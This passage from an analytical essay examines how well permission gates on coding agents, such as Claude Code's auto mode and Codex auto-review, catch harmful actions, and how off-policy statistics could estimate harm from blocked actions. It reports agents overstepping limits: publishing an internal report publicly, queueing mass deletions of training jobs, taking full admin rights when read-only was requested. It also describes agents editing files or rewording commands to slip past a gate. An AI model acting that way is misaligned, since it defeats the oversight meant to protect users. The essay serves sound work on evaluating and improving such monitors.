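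Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to decide which parts of the transcript the classifier should see. A system usually does better on cases its developers used for tuning than on new ones, so 17% may be too low for that reason as well.

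Even if both error rates were exactly right, they would not show how often a block was justified. That also depends on how common dangerous calls are, which Anthropic does not report. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false positive rate, the share of blocks that stop a dangerous action would be:

| Dangerous calls among all calls | Blocks that stop a dangerous action |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
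| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |

Calibration depends on this share rather than on the two error rates.

### A dangerous command that never ran

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

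Anthropic reports that testers stopped 143 commands and auto mode stopped 937. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

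The study did not need to observe outcomes because its designers had decided in advance that the commands were dangerous. It measures how often each reviewer recognized an obvious danger (13.6% of the time for the testers and 89% for auto mode), not how much damage the commands would have done. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for the study, even though a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

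The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code. Their attention also declined. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The overall gap is so wide that auto mode very probably detects obvious dangers better than a tired user does.

The 89% may be less precise than 1,053 trials suggest, because many of the trials may have repeated the same commands. Anthropic does not give the number of distinct commands. If there were only nine, used equally often, and auto mode always missed one and always caught the other eight, its rate would also be 89%.

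The testers also stopped a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed (5.2%) than of those it blocked (14.6%). If the same holds for real actions, a test set built from dangers that people noticed will contain too few of the actions that auto mode misses. This is another reason to suspect that the 17% from March is too low.

### Human denials as a substitute for harm

De-Arteaga and colleagues use experts' consistent decisions in place of missing outcomes. The figures from August suggest that users' decisions on permission prompts would be a poor substitute for those outcomes. Users approved 97% of prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic noted in May that users give each prompt less attention as they see more of them.

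Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. At the August rate, users reject 30 of the 1,000. If they notice harmful actions as rarely as the testers did, one or two of the 30 rejections stop a harmful action, and the other eight or nine harmful actions run. A developer who treated every rejected action as harmful would be wrong about 28 or 29 of the 30, and would also record most of the harmful actions as safe.

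The 1% is invented, and Anthropic's employees may be more careful than the testers. Anthropic also selected the 52 actions by hand, so it presumably left out cases where an employee had merely changed her mind. Hand selection can remove bad labels, but the set would still omit dangers that nobody noticed.

People also reject proposals for reasons unrelated to harm. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is probably because users read the plans and often want the work done another way, not because plans are thirteen times as dangerous as commands.

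### Flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closest to measuring harm. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, drawn only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 severity corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

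These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. The pipeline flags all of these, along with some harmless sessions. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, a blocked deletion made the pipeline more likely to flag a session. Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or what triggers a flag. It notes that the gap held at every severity level, but flagging more harmless sessions would also lower auto mode's share at every level.

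Users also chose which mode to work in. Auto mode did not become the default until August, and Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions offer more chances to delete a production database, regardless of which mode is safer. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because an auto mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

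Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reported that manual approval was more than twice as likely to result in harmful actions. The comparison cannot support this causal claim unless we know how the pipeline flagged sessions and how users chose their mode.

A randomized comparison of the two modes would help show whether switching modes reduces harm overall, provided the model's grades were accurate. It would still reveal little about the stopped actions, because the harm in a session comes from actions that ran.

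### Incidents that auto mode "prevented"

Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after the upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

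Whether each block prevented harm depends on what would have happened without it. The deletions are the strongest case, because they would have ended running jobs. Publishing the report would have caused harm only if its contents were confidential and someone outside the company found it. Granting the administrative role would have done no damage by itself, but it would have made a later mistake or break-in much worse. It can be reasonable to want a gate to stop all three, but counting all three as prevented harms confuses a risk of harm with harm that would have happened.

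Anthropic chose these examples for an announcement and didn't say how many blocks it chose them from. They show that auto mode sometimes blocks actions that should be blocked, but not how often it does so.

A count of blocks does not measure how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if none of its sessions contained a dangerous action.

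### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. It runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and blocks network access. When Codex requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent can review the request in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the reviewer's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

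The reviewer's approval rate is 99.1% of the requests it saw, or 99.93% of all actions if one includes those that stayed in the sandbox. Anthropic's 0.4% uses a third denominator, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two gates.

Trębacz and colleagues calculated the 99.1% figure from requests from March 2026 that users had approved, so it uses a user's approval as a proxy for a harmless outcome. The testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so some requests in the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous ones that the reviewer caught and the user missed.

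Those disagreements could be unusually informative. Because users had approved the requests, the actions presumably ran, including the ones the reviewer would have stopped. OpenAI could have examined the consequences of each. The results would apply only to actions that users were willing to approve, but the consequences would be observed rather than guessed. Trębacz and colleagues report the approval rate but not what the actions did.

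The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of dangerous actions, in which an agent transfers data unintentionally, weakens security or does something irreversible. As in the tester study, the designers decided what counted as dangerous, so this figure also measures detection.

### Independent tests with known labels

Independent researchers have tested auto mode on tasks for which they had labels or outcomes. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that the researchers had labeled as ones it should stop (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%).

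Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, for instance, the agent often edited the underlying files instead. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result differs from Anthropic's 17% because they used a different set of tasks, and they do not claim that the two results conflict. That seems right, and it means that auto mode's miss rate depends on the tasks it is given. A team whose requests are often vague should expect a miss rate above 17%, though probably below 81%, since the researchers deliberately made every request ambiguous.

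Because every action in the test had a label, readers can also estimate how many blocks were correct. The percentages are consistent with 91 actions that the classifier should have blocked and 69 that it should have allowed. If those were the counts, it blocked 27 of the first group and 22 of the second, so 27 of its 49 blocks (55%) were correct. Anthropic's figures do not allow this calculation. The labels show whether an action was acceptable, not what damage it did.

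In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated containers and observed the damage directly. Under auto mode, 14.8% of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark ended in harm. They also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command calls a tool that deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't, and 62.7% of these ended in harm. Each of the 102 had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked a needed command in 3.9% of the twins.

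Reading commands more carefully would not be enough to tell the twins apart. For example, "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions in a separate file. A classifier that sees only the request and the command has to give both cases the same risk. If half the twins are dangerous, giving every command a 50% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the dangerous twins from the safe ones.

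These results concern auto mode's design more than the product people use, because Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a model from another company as the agent. Without an approval step, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of the SABER tasks and 71.6% of the tasks with hidden damage. Those runs used different software around the agent, so comparing their rates with auto mode's does not isolate how much harm auto mode prevents.

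### A changing gate, and blocked actions that run later

Anthropic's March figures also describe an older version of auto mode. The classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and by September the default model was Sonnet 5. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that might discard it, and gives the classifier the result. Anthropic has also added many rules about what to block. Each change can alter both error rates, so a figure for one version may not hold for the next.

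Auto mode has been the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week for Pro, Max and Team plans. As fewer people review commands by hand, researchers will have fewer human denials from which to build another test set like the 52. The remaining manual sessions may also become less typical, since more of them will come from users who turned auto mode off.

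Some blocked actions eventually run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code lists recent blocks, and a user can approve one so that Claude may retry it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature in Codex, which keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation and lets the user approve a single retry of one exact action. The reviewer also examines the retry and may deny it again.

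If the companies recorded what the retried actions did, they would know the outcomes of some of the actions their gates had stopped. Users presumably retry the actions they think were blocked by mistake, so the harm rate among retried actions would probably be lower than the rate for all stopped actions.

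## Off-policy evaluation of logged decisions

A gate may allow one remote deletion and block a similar one because a different person reviewed it or because a model-based classifier gave a different answer. An analyst who knows how likely each deletion was to run can then use the ones that ran to estimate the outcomes of the ones that did not. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. To check whether stated risks are calibrated, the analyst evaluates a rule that allows every action, because a stated risk is a claim about what would happen if the action ran.

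### Weighting outcomes by the chance of seeing them

Take again the 1,000 deletions of which 18 of the 900 local ones and 32 of the 100 remote ones would cause harm. Suppose the gate allows every local deletion and gives each remote one a 25% chance of running. On average, the log then looks like this:

| Deletions | Proposed | Execution probability | Ran | Harms seen | Weight | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
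| Local | 900 | 1 | 900 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Remote | 100 | 0.25 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | | 925 | 26 | | 50 |

The raw harm rate is 26 in 925, or 2.8%. The inverse-probability estimator divides each observed harm by the execution probability of the action that caused it:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Dᵢ·Yᵢ / e(xᵢ)

Each remote deletion that ran counts four times, once for itself and once for each of three deletions that the gate stopped. The estimate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is the true rate.

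A single harmful remote deletion shows why the estimator is unbiased. The deletion runs a quarter of the time, adding 4 to the sum when it runs and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1, the same as if every action ran. In general, the average of D·Y/e(x) among actions with record x is e(x)·P(Y(1) = 1 | x)/e(x). The execution probabilities cancel, leaving P(Y(1) = 1 | x).

The cancellation works only if harmful and harmless actions with the same record are equally likely to run. The monitor that could detect unmerged work breaks this condition. It let half of its 1,000 deletions run, so an analyst would give each deletion that ran a weight of 2. The 50 observed harms would then count as 100, giving an estimated harm rate of 10% when the true rate was 20%.

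An unbiased estimate can also be very noisy. With an execution probability of 0.25, the estimate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the gate let through only one remote deletion in fifty, more than half of such logs would contain no harmful remote deletion and give an estimate of 1.8%. About a third would contain one, which would have a weight of 50 and raise the estimate to 6.8%. The estimates would still average 5% over many logs, but the developer has only one log.

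If the gate stops every remote deletion, the weight is 1/0 and the estimator is undefined. A program that adds up the executed actions and divides by 1,000 will still return 1.8%, which amounts to assuming that no remote deletion is harmful. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper on how agents choose tools, reports the value in such cases as "not identified".

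### Adding a prediction for every action

The doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted probability of harm, q(x), for every proposed action, including those that the gate stopped. It then uses the executed actions to correct the predictions:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ) + Dᵢ·(Yᵢ − q(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)]

Say a model correctly predicts a 2% risk of harm for local deletions but predicts 20% for remote ones, where the true risk is 32%. Its predictions add up to 38 harms. For the 25 remote deletions that ran, it predicted 5 harms, but 8 occurred. The three extra harms each get a weight of 4, which adds 12 and brings the total to the correct 50.

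The estimator is "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the predictions or the execution probabilities are right. The table shows the average estimate with the correct execution probability, 0.25, and with an incorrect one, 0.5.

| Predicted risk of remote deletions | Analyst uses 0.25 | Analyst uses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (correct) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% (too low) | 5.0% | 4.4% |

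When both the predictions and the weights are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Here the prediction for remote deletions is 12 percentage points too low, their weights are half what they should be, and they make up a tenth of all actions, so the estimate is 0.6 points too low. It is still closer to the true rate than the estimate from the predictions alone (3.8%) or the mistaken weights alone (3.4%). But the correction can also make the estimate worse. If the analyst believed the execution probability was 0.05, the three extra harms would count as 60 and the estimate would be 9.8%.

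Where e(x) is zero, there are no executed actions to correct the model's prediction, so the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the model. For example, if remote deletions are never executed, a model that predicts their consequences would have been trained on local deletions.

Li tested these estimators in a simulated company where an agent handles documents, support tickets and customer discounts with eleven tools. The logging program usually chose the cheapest tool it was permitted to use and otherwise chose at random, so Li knew the execution probabilities exactly. He could also run the alternatives to check each estimate. When the share of random choices fell from 30% to 5%, the average error rose from 0.031 to 0.073 for the inverse-probability estimator and from 0.013 to 0.033 for the doubly robust estimator, on a scale where a successful task is worth 1 before costs.

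The doubly robust estimator had the smallest error in all nine of Li's original settings. When Li gave the prediction model a better target to learn, the predictions alone had about half the error of the doubly robust estimate in one setting (0.014 against 0.027). In another, where conditions had changed since the model's training, the predictions alone had an error of 0.095, against 0.023 for the doubly robust estimate. The estimator's correction to the predictions adds noise, so it is worth using when the predictions may be badly wrong. This is likely to be the case for a model of harm trained on the actions that a gate allowed.

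### Calibration curves and Brier scores

To draw a calibration curve, the analyst groups actions by stated risk. In each group, she divides the weighted harms, Σ D·Y/e(x), by the total weight of the executed actions, Σ D/e(x). If the gate had given all 1,000 deletions a stated risk of 5%, the raw rate of 2.8% would suggest that it overestimated the risk, but the weighted rate of 5% shows that it was calibrated.

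The weights change the curve only if actions with the same stated risk have different chances of running, which can happen when something else also influences the decision, such as a rule about remote branches or a human reviewer. If the gate decides on the stated risk alone, every action in a narrow group has the same weight, so the weights cancel out and the raw rate is already right.

The Brier score needs the weights even when the curve doesn't, because it averages over all the groups. Rambachan and colleagues write many performance measures as a known quantity plus a known multiple of the missing outcome. Since Y(1) is either 0 or 1, the squared error is

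(r − Y(1))² = r² + (1 − 2r)·Y(1).

The analyst knows r for every action, so only Y(1) has to be estimated, and either of the two estimators can do this. For the deletions, the score is 0.0025 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The unweighted score of the executed deletions is 0.028, which looks better only because the gate stopped most of the harmful deletions.

### Approvers of different strictness

These methods require execution probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for the risky actions, and few developers randomize their gates. Variation can also arise naturally, because some people approve more than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues) uses such differences among judges to compare a predictive model with human decision-makers. Its method, called contraction, does this without estimating any missing outcomes.

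Suppose the strict and lenient monitors from the earlier example are human reviewers, each with 1,000 randomly assigned deletions. The strict one allows 500 (50 harms) and the lenient one 900 (140 harms). A developer wants to know whether a new classifier would do better than the strict reviewer if it also allowed half of all deletions. In the algorithm as Mathioudakis, in *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labeled Data*, sets it out, she would proceed as follows:

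1. Find the most lenient reviewer and take all 1,000 deletions that he reviewed.
2. Keep the 900 that he allowed, since their outcomes are known.
3. Rank these 900 by the classifier's stated risk.
4. Remove the 400 with the highest risk. Together with the 100 that the reviewer stopped, this makes 500 stopped deletions.
5. Count the harms among the remaining 500 and divide by 1,000.

If the remaining deletions caused 20 harms, the classifier's failure rate is 2%, compared with the strict reviewer's 5%, so the classifier would have prevented more harm with the same number of stops. This comparison holds even if the reviewers used information that is missing from the log, because random assignment gives each reviewer the same mix of hidden risks.

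Contraction assumes that the classifier would also have stopped the 100 deletions that the lenient reviewer stopped. If it would have allowed 30 of them, the estimate could be wrong by up to three percentage points in either direction. Mathioudakis lists agreement between the model and the most lenient decision-maker among the factors that affect the method's accuracy. Contraction also cannot evaluate a rule that allows more than the 90% that the most lenient reviewer allowed. It therefore helps a developer choose among stricter gates, but it does not show what the 100 stopped deletions would have done.

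Mathioudakis proposes estimating the unobserved outcomes with a statistical model. If a judge jails a defendant whose recorded details suggest low risk, the judge probably saw something worrying that wasn't recorded, so the model raises the defendant's estimated risk. This inference assumes the judge had a good reason, but a developer who rejects an agent's command may not have one.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the decision-maker's identity as an instrumental variable and work out when the missing harm rate can be calculated exactly from it. For two reviewers, their formula divides the difference in harms by the difference in approvals. The lenient reviewer allowed 400 more deletions and saw 90 more harms, so the estimate is 90/400, or 22.5%.

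The true rate in this example is 20%. The formula is exact only if the lenient reviewer's extra approvals are unrelated to hidden risk, and here they are slightly related. Of the 200 harmful deletions in each set, the lenient reviewer allowed 140 and the strict reviewer allowed 50, a difference of 45 percentage points. Of the 800 harmless ones, he allowed 760 and she allowed 450, a difference of 39 points. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, and derive the tightest bounds that hold without them.

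Random assignment of reviewers is the assumption least likely to hold for coding agents. Courts often assign judges roughly at random, but a developer usually reviews her own agent's commands. A company might also send production commands to its senior engineers, who may be stricter and would be reviewing riskier commands. Reviewers must also affect the outcome only by allowing or stopping the action, and this assumption fails if one reviewer tends to correct commands before approving them.

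### Changed thresholds and new versions

A developer who relaxes a gate can see outcomes that she could not see before. In the example of 10,000 monthly actions, the gate blocked the 200 actions rated 40% likely to cause harm because its threshold was 20%. If she raises the threshold to 50% in July, that month's 200 such actions will run, and about 80 harms among them would support the rating.

To apply July's result to June, she must assume that the agent proposed similar actions in both months. This assumption could fail if a new version of the agent is released, or if users give it riskier work once it stops interrupting them. Such changes often happen together, as they did when Anthropic updated auto mode between March and September 2026.

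A new classifier also produces new ratings, so its record does not directly test the old classifier's ratings. To test those, the developer can have the old classifier rate the actions that the new one allowed. If it would have blocked some of them, she can see what happened when they ran, but a stricter new classifier provides no such cases.

Even under a fixed threshold, an analyst can compare actions just below and just above it, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Actions rated 19% and 21% should be similar, but the gate allows the first and stops the second. Suppose 20% of the actions just below the threshold cause harm, and harm follows in 6% of the cases just above it even though the gate stopped the action. Stopping an action near the threshold then prevents harm about 14% of the time, which helps the developer decide whether to move the threshold slightly.

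The comparison gives only one point on the calibration curve. The harm rate among actions rated just below 20% approximates P(Y(1) = 1) for actions rated exactly 20%, provided that the true risk doesn't jump there. Actions rated 40% remain untested because no actions with ratings near 40% ran. The comparison can also fail at the threshold if an agent rewords commands until the gate accepts them, because some dangerous actions will then be rated just below the threshold and will differ from the actions just above it. A developer who uses different thresholds for different projects gets several points on the curve, but each applies only to the kind of project it came from.

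### Noise in a model-based gate

A classifier that is a language model and samples its answers may give different verdicts on the same command. Some risky actions would then have a chance of running even though nobody planned it. The developer can estimate that chance, e(x), by running the classifier on the same input a hundred times without executing the command. If the classifier approves the command five times, e(x) is about 0.05.

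When a classifier sees only what the log records, random variation in its decisions comes close to a randomized experiment. Two actions with identical inputs have the same stated risk and, on average, the same hidden risk, so if only one runs, it is a fair sample of both. The developer needs the exact input and the same version of the classifier, and must account for any later step that could overrule it, such as a user's approval.

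The noise is probably largest in borderline cases and negligible in the clearest ones. A hundred refusals in a row are consistent with an execution probability from zero to about 3%, so they can't establish overlap. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate precisely enough to use as weights. If the classifier accepts a command twice in a hundred trials when the true chance is 4%, the weight will be 50 instead of 25. An agent may also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the command has a 14% chance of running within three attempts.

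### Users who switch checks off

When users turn a gate off, actions it would have blocked go ahead, and their outcomes may be observable. The developer can have the gate rate these actions afterwards and compare the ratings with any harm the actions caused. This could provide a lot of data on actions with high ratings, which the other sources mostly lack.

An analyst can use sessions with the gate off to estimate the harm that blocked actions would have caused only if users who switch it off face the same risks as those who keep it on, after adjusting for what the log records. That seems unlikely. A developer may turn the gate off because she is working in a disposable container, where deleting everything does no harm. The low harm rate in her sessions would make the gate look overcautious. If the people who turn it off are careless, their sessions could make it look too lenient.

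Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study a similar problem, in which users choose their language model. A difficult code repository may affect both a developer's choice of assistant and whether the resulting patch works, so comparing logged success rates is misleading. Jin and Syrgkanis combine the usage log with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and with a simulator that reruns each model on stored inputs.

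The simulator shows what each model would have produced, and the experiment shows how well outputs of that kind turn out. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, these two sources are enough to recover each model's average performance. The log only reduces the error of the estimate. They tested six ways of using it, and none was best in every setting.

Jin and Syrgkanis's combination of a simulator and an experiment would carry over to a gate on an agent's commands, although their setting does not include stopped actions. Rerunning the agent can show which commands it would propose, and outcomes from randomly allowed commands can show how often such commands cause harm. The proof requires the experiment to cover every kind of output that the simulator produces, so the effects of commands that nobody ever runs would remain unknown. The proof also covers only a single response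 to a single input, and Jin and Syrgkanis note that their assumptions fail for repeated interactions, which is how an agent works.

### A clue that the gate did not use

*Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to decisions such as loans, where rejection produces no outcome. It defines the value of a rule as E[Y(1)·π(x)], where Y(1) is the outcome if a case is approved and π(x) is the probability that the rule approves it, so a rejected case counts as zero. This leaves out Y(0), the corresponding term for rejection, but calibration doesn't need it, because when Y(1) is harm and π(x) = 1, the measure is the harm rate if every action ran.

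They look for a shadow variable, a recorded feature that helps predict the outcome but is independent of the decision once the outcome and the other features are known. This replaces the assumption that the log contains everything that influenced the decision. Their example is a job applicant's age, which may be related to performance but should not affect who gets hired.

The monitor that could see unmerged work shows how this helps. Suppose the log of its 1,000 deletions also records whether each branch had recent commits:

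| Branch | Proposed | Ran, harmful | Ran, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent commits | 480 | 40 | 180 |
| No recent commits | 520 | 10 | 270 |

If the monitor's chance of allowing a deletion depends on whether it is harmful, but not otherwise on the age of the commits, then every executed harmful deletion should get the same weight, a, and every executed harmless one the same weight, b. In each age group, the weighted deletions must add up to the number proposed, so 40a + 180b = 480 and 10a + 270b = 520. This gives a = 4 and b ≈ 1.78. The 50 observed harms therefore represent 200 of the 1,000 proposed deletions, which gives the true rate of 20%, compared with 10% under the ordinary weights.

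The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If the monitor were more likely to flag recent branches, the executed harms might have been 32 and 18 instead of 40 and 10, and the same calculation would give 33%. This is a concern because branches with recent commits are more likely to contain unmerged work. Chu and colleagues also assume that every case has some chance of approval, so their method addresses unobserved confounding but not a gate that always blocks an action.

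### When a stop changes the rest of the session

The estimators described so far treat each action as a separate decision, but an agent reacts to being blocked. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports what agents did after a guard called AttriGuard blocked their actions. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized actions in one experiment, and in 12 of those sessions the agent went on to achieve what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine actions that were equivalent to authorized ones, and the agent achieved the authorized outcome in none of those sessions.

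The wording of a denial can also affect how many tasks an agent completes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when it simply denied forbidden calls, and 70.9% when it denied them with feedback. The rate with feedback was not significantly different from the rate without the guard.

To estimate how much harm a whole session would cause without the gate, an analyst must use sessions in which every action ran. Each of these sessions is weighted by the product of 1/e(x) over all its decisions, where e(x) is the execution probability. Ten decisions with an execution probability of 0.5 give a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If 10,000 sessions each had ten such decisions, about ten sessions would run without a stop, and the estimate would depend entirely on them. One more harmful session among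 those ten would raise the estimated harm rate by about ten percentage points.

A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each executed case. It is 769 for the 925 deletions in the first table. If the gate let only two of the 100 remote deletions run, each with a weight of 50, it would fall to about 170. The effective sample size is ten for the ten uninterrupted sessions.

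A long session can still have a small weight. If a gate allows each of a hundred routine calls with a probability of 99.6%, the session's weight is about 1.5. The weight becomes very large when the session includes actions that the gate usually stops, and a single action that it always stops makes the weight undefined.

The weights are far larger when comparing two agents, because an agent chooses among countless possible texts at every step. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four benchmarks. They scored how well each estimator ranked agents of known quality, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Inverse-probability weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15. A version of inverse-probability weighting that divides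 by the total weight averaged 0.48, but when sessions were long, its estimate came to depend on a single session. If only the gate changes, the agent's own probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the problem is milder for a developer comparing gates.

Their alternative is to learn a model of the environment from the logs and run the new agent inside it. This method averaged 0.82 on a measure of how well it ranked agents, though most of the tests involved only five variants of one agent, made by mixing in random actions. The score also doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimates themselves, since a model can rank agents correctly even if all its estimates of harm are ten times too high.

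For calibration, the developer can estimate what would happen if one action ran and the gate then carried on as before, without estimating the result of the whole session. The weight is then 1/e(x) for that action. The hard part is then labeling the actions. Li warns against copying a session's final result onto each of its steps, so if a database is missing at the end, somebody has to find out which command destroyed it.

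### Research on agents' tool-call logs

No published study appears to use off-policy evaluation to estimate what an agent's stopped actions would have done. Li's working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, comes closest. Its setup includes tool calls, permissions and exact execution probabilities, but removes forbidden calls before the agent chooses. A forbidden call therefore has an execution probability of zero, and Li points out that neither a new permission nor a powerful model creates evidence about an action that nobody has tried.

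Li shows that an analyst can sometimes compare two rules without being able to evaluate either one alone. If both rules make the same choice wherever the untested actions matter, the unknown outcomes cancel, as they did for the two gates with identical ratings for stopped actions. Li built rules that kept the old rule's choice wherever untested actions mattered, and in all five tests the difference from the old rule was identifiable. However, he had too little data to establish an improvement in any of the 15 runs on public tasks.

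*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies the method to people's conversations with a health coach that chooses tools and a style of reply. Nobody had recorded the probabilities of those choices, so the researchers estimated them from the logs. Their estimates for tool choices had a calibration error of 0.157. An error of that size could turn an execution probability of 0.25 into 0.41, and so a weight of 4 into 2.4. Users rated only 80% of replies, so the researchers also modeled the chance that a reply gets a rating. An agent's developer would need the same correction if she checked only some of the executed actions for harm.

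Estimating the probability of each choice afterwards is harder for a gate than for a health coach, because the most important probabilities are close to zero. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the probabilities when the choices are made. Li's logs store the full set of available actions, the permissions in force and the probability of each choice. A gate's log would also need the gate's risk estimate, the classifier's version and its full input.

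## Harm labels from judges and simulated tools

When a gate always blocks some kind of action, reweighting the log cannot recover the missing outcomes. The easiest substitute is to have a person or a language model read the proposed action and predict what it would have done. Alternatively, a model can simulate the tool by taking the agent's command and returning a made-up but plausible result. A judge then checks the simulated session for signs of harm.

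Either method can label every stopped action without putting a real file at risk. But the labels are also predictions, so they test a gate well only if the judge has information the gate lacks, or at least makes different mistakes. Anthropic's model graded harm in sessions where the actions had run, whereas a judge of stopped actions has no results to use.

### Models that play the part of the tool

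*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, a model-simulated sandbox for agents. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated 311 tools across 144 test cases, and a language model judged the agents' behavior. Testing took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in real sandboxes.

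Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be real-world risks. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged failures that the reviewers rejected, not the share of harmless runs that were flagged. The 68.8% also leaves out any harm that the simulation missed, and it is based on the reviewers' judgment rather than on observed damage.

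Simulated harm rates should not be taken at face value. The safest agent in the ToolEmu tests failed 23.9% of the time. If reviewers would accept 68.8% of those failures as valid, its failure rate drops to about 16%, plus any failures the simulation missed.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, later compared simulated tools with real execution. They gave seven language models the current data in a small software environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked each model to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The models predicted the resulting data correctly in 99% to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something.

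The test is strict, since one wrong timestamp counts as a failure, and the models answered without extended reasoning. But they also left out side effects, and when a call made five or more changes, many models predicted none. These omissions are a serious weakness for estimating harm, because a deletion does harm by changing stored data.

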